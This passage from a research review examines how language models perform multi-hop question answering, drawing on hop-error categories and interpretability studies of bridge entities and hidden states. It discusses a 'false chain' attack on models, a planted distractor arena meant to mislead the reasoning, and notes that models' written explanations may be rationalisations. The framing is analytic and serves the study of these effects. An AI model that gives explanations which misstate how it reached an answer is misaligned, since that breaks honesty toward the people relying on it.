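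They counted a new hop whenever the reasoning drew evidence from another document, then compared the result with the reference chain. This gave seven categories. The examples below illustrate these categories using the hockey question with a false chain present.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | The team's home arena was the Colisée, which seats 3,677 |
| Right number, one or more wrong | The team's home arena was the Maple Leaf Arena, which seats 4,500 |
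| Too few hops, all correct | The Colisée seats 3,677, with no mention of the team |
| Too few, one or more wrong | The Maple Leaf Arena seats 4,500, with no mention of the team |
| Extra hops before or between the required ones | The reasoning considers the Maple Leaf Arena, rejects it, then follows the correct chain |
| Extra hops afterwards | The reasoning completes the correct chain, then describes the Maple Leaf Arena |
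| Question misinterpreted | The reasoning sets out to find the playoff arena |

A model that follows a false chain should make the right number of hops with wrong content, or misinterpret the question if it starts by looking for the playoff arena. A missing hop is more typical of a last-hop shortcut. Extra hops are harder to judge, because a careful reader would also compare the two arenas before choosing one, and a model under attack could make more of them simply because it noticed the difference.

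Yadav and colleagues used ordinary distractors, so their counts do not test these predictions. Extra hops were the most persistent error across their models and datasets. Most models made exactly the right hops in about 80% of responses on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while the larger models did so in 45% to 65% of responses on MuSiQue.

Longer chains seemed much harder for the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters. It made exactly the right hops on 53% of two-hop MuSiQue questions, 16% of three-hop and 9% of four-hop. However, these percentages are consistent with groups of only 30, 19 and 11 questions, so the 9% probably represents one response.

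The annotators also marked responses as "overthinking" if they included unnecessary details from the gold paragraphs or kept rechecking the same fact. Averaged over the six models, the rate was 28% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, 25% on HotpotQA and 49% on MuSiQue. Yadav and colleagues conclude that overthinking causes wrong answers, and that on the two easier datasets it almost always leads to one. The second claim cannot be right for 2WikiMultiHopQA, because they report near-perfect accuracy there, so most of the responses marked as overthinking must have been correct. Difficult questions may simply produce both longer reasoning and more errors.

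DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions very accurately, but its hops matched the reference chain much less often. Some mismatches may have been harmless extra hops. In other cases, the answer may have come from somewhere other than the written chain.

### Why a stated chain may not be the one that produced the answer

A model generates its explanation like any other text, by predicting one word after another. If it has memorised that the Colisée seats 3,677 people, it can still write a two-hop explanation that ends with that number. Yadav and colleagues cite causal analyses by Bao and others suggesting that models' explanations are often rationalisations of this kind. Their own categories describe the text of an explanation and cannot establish what produced the answer.

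A missing written hop is also weak evidence of a shortcut, because the model may have worked out the bridge entity internally.

Researchers could test whether a written hop affects the answer by changing the hop. For example, they could stop the model after it names the Colisée, replace the name with "Maple Leaf Arena", and let the model continue. If it still answers 3,677, the written name probably had little influence. If it switches to 4,500, the written name affected the answer, at least in that altered response.

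### Detecting the bridge entity inside a model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each word or part of a word, every layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state. Researchers can apply the model's final word-prediction step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and see which words this makes most likely. They study hops that the model does not write down by asking it for an immediate answer.

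In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who built HotpotQA.

For the first hop, the researchers took the hidden state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and measured the probability it assigned to the first part of Stevie Wonder's name. They then changed the song to "Thriller", or changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist". They counted a success if the probability was higher with the original description.

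For the second hop, they altered the hidden state slightly in the direction that most increased this probability. They checked whether the model's prediction became more like its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If *p* and *q* are the two sets of next-word probabilities, the similarity score is

−½[*H*(*p*, *q*) + *H*(*q*, *p*)], where *H*(*p*, *q*) = −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ.

A higher score means more similar predictions. The table shows the percentage of successes at the best layer for each model.

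| Test | Chance | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song changed | 50 | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, relation changed | 50 | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 50 | 64 | 65 | 61 |

Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second. The smallest model passed both tests for up to 46% of prompts when the song changed and 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance.

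A tiny change in the right direction counts as a success, even if the final answer is wrong, so these figures do not mean that the model chained facts on 46% of the prompts. The joint result is also close to the 45% (71% of 64%) expected if the two tests were independent. It is evidence that each hop occurs more often than chance, but adds little evidence that one hop leads to the other.

The results varied widely by type of question. Yang and colleagues report strong evidence for both hops in up to 23% of their 52 types. Their threshold was success on at least 64% of a type's prompts (80% of 80%), although their summary gives it as more than 80%.

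Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used a different detector, Patchscopes. It inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe the entity that the state represents. They tested six models on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for which the bridge entity is John Lennon. To reduce shortcuts, they discarded a prompt if the model still gave the right answer after they removed either the song or the word "performer".

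Across models, Patchscopes found the bridge entity in 46% to 75% of correctly answered cases and the final answer in 71% to 86%. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 63% and 86%, so both were detectable in somewhere between 49% and 63% of its cases. On average, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 27 of 80 and the answer around layer 31.

Detecting an entity does not show that the model used it. When Llama 3 70B could recall both facts but answered the combined question incorrectly, Patchscopes still found the bridge entity in 57% of cases. The test is also lenient, because it inserts each hidden state at every layer of the second prompt, samples three descriptions each time, and counts the entity as found if any description names it.

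### Supplying or moving the intermediate answer

Changing the hidden state can show whether a missing bridge entity explains a failure. *Memory Injections* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2023), an early example, tested two sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. One prompt was an unfinished sentence that the model had to complete with the country off whose coast the world's largest coral reef lies. The researchers converted "The Great Barrier Reef" into a vector, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it to the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words. This raised the probability of "Australia" by 189%.

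On 106 handwritten prompts, such injections raised the probability of the correct next word by an average of 45% in the smaller model and 68% in the larger one. On 1,000 generated prompts, the gains were 424% and 204%. The starting probability for the largest gain averaged only 0.086%, so even a fivefold increase leaves it below half a percent. Sakarvadia and colleagues also used the same prompts to choose the best layer and strength for the injections.

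Random words usually lowered the probability, and none helped as much as the relevant entity, so the content of the injection mattered. But the Great Barrier Reef is closely associated with Australia, so its name could make "Australia" more likely without the model completing a second hop. Sakarvadia (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, extended the experiments to other open models, including the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

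Biran and colleagues copied the hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, without adding a name, and ran the rest of the model again, a method they call back-patching. For 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the word they patched, at least one choice of layers produced the correct answer. They suggest that models sometimes find the bridge entity too late, after the layers that could use it to look up the next fact. Because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted any success, these percentages don't measure how much a practical method would gain.

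*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), examined this problem in an eight-layer model trained from scratch on invented symbols. The training data included every individual fact but only some of the two-hop combinations. The model solved new combinations if the second fact had appeared as a second hop in training. Otherwise its accuracy stayed near chance, even though it had learned both facts.

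In both situations, the lower layers formed a usable representation of the bridge entity. When the model answered a question about a single fact, those layers also found the answer, and the upper layers only had to pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learned to look up that fact from a bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the same layers twice, so that the second hop could use the lookup ability learned for the first.

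### Whether the hops occur in order

*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes the typical process as an internal chain of thought spread across the layers, in which early layers find the bridge entity and later ones use it. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order holds for longer chains by applying Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops.

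When Llama 3 answered two-hop questions correctly, the bridge entity became detectable at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. For four-hop questions, the final answer became detectable at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6. A model may therefore begin to favour the final answer before working through the chain, perhaps because words in the question are associated with that answer.

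The reversal was less consistent in GPT-J. On its four-hop questions, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5, but this comparison includes only 42 questions. Liu and colleagues found other signs of association in GPT-J. Its answers depended more on early activity at the end of the question than on activity at the name the question starts from, while the opposite was true of Llama 3.

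These results weaken the case for a strict sequence of hops. They do not rule out chaining on two-hop questions, where neither model showed a reversal. Bhuiya and colleagues' attack consists of two-hop questions.

### Recalled facts and supplied facts

All the internal studies above require a model to recall facts learned in training. When those facts are real, the model may also have memorised the answer to the whole question. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) report in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that Yang's team later attributed most, but not all, of models' success on two-hop questions without written steps to such memorisation.

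To exclude it, they trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned 693 such pairs, along with worked two-hop questions for 450 of them. They then had to answer two-hop questions about the other 243, such as where Russ's spouse was born.

The models had learned the individual facts and could usually combine them if they wrote out the steps, but otherwise performed at chance. The exception was when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, where they succeeded without written steps. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training.

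Balesni and colleagues tested whether the models failed because the facts were stored in the wrong order. They trained Llama 3 to store the first fact of each pair in its lower layers and the second in higher ones, but it still failed. If order had been the only problem, the models should have answered about half the questions correctly even without this training, since about half the pairs would have been in the right order by chance. Biran and colleagues' explanation may therefore account for some failures on real facts, but not for this one.

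The difference between recalled and supplied facts matters for false chains. Both gold paragraphs in the hockey question contain "Androscoggin Bank Colisée", so the model does not have to recall either fact. A model's failure to combine recalled facts is therefore little reason to expect it to fail here. A model may remember 3,677 from training, but it almost certainly has to get 4,500 from the supplied text.

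None of the studies cited here examined internal activity under a parse-based attack. The closest is probably Meng and colleagues' text-erasing experiment, but it tracked only the probability of the answer and included no false chains. The studies of internal activity also used small or older models, none among the strongest of 2026.

Such a study would need to do more than detect the bridge entity. The context names both arenas, so either name could appear in the hidden states merely because the model had read it. A more informative test would leave the text unchanged but replace the hidden states that represent the Colisée as the chosen arena with those that represent the Maple Leaf Arena in that role. If the answer changed from 3,677 to 4,500, and a similar replacement with an unrelated arena did not have the same effect, that would be good evidence that the model was using the bridge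 entity to find the capacity.
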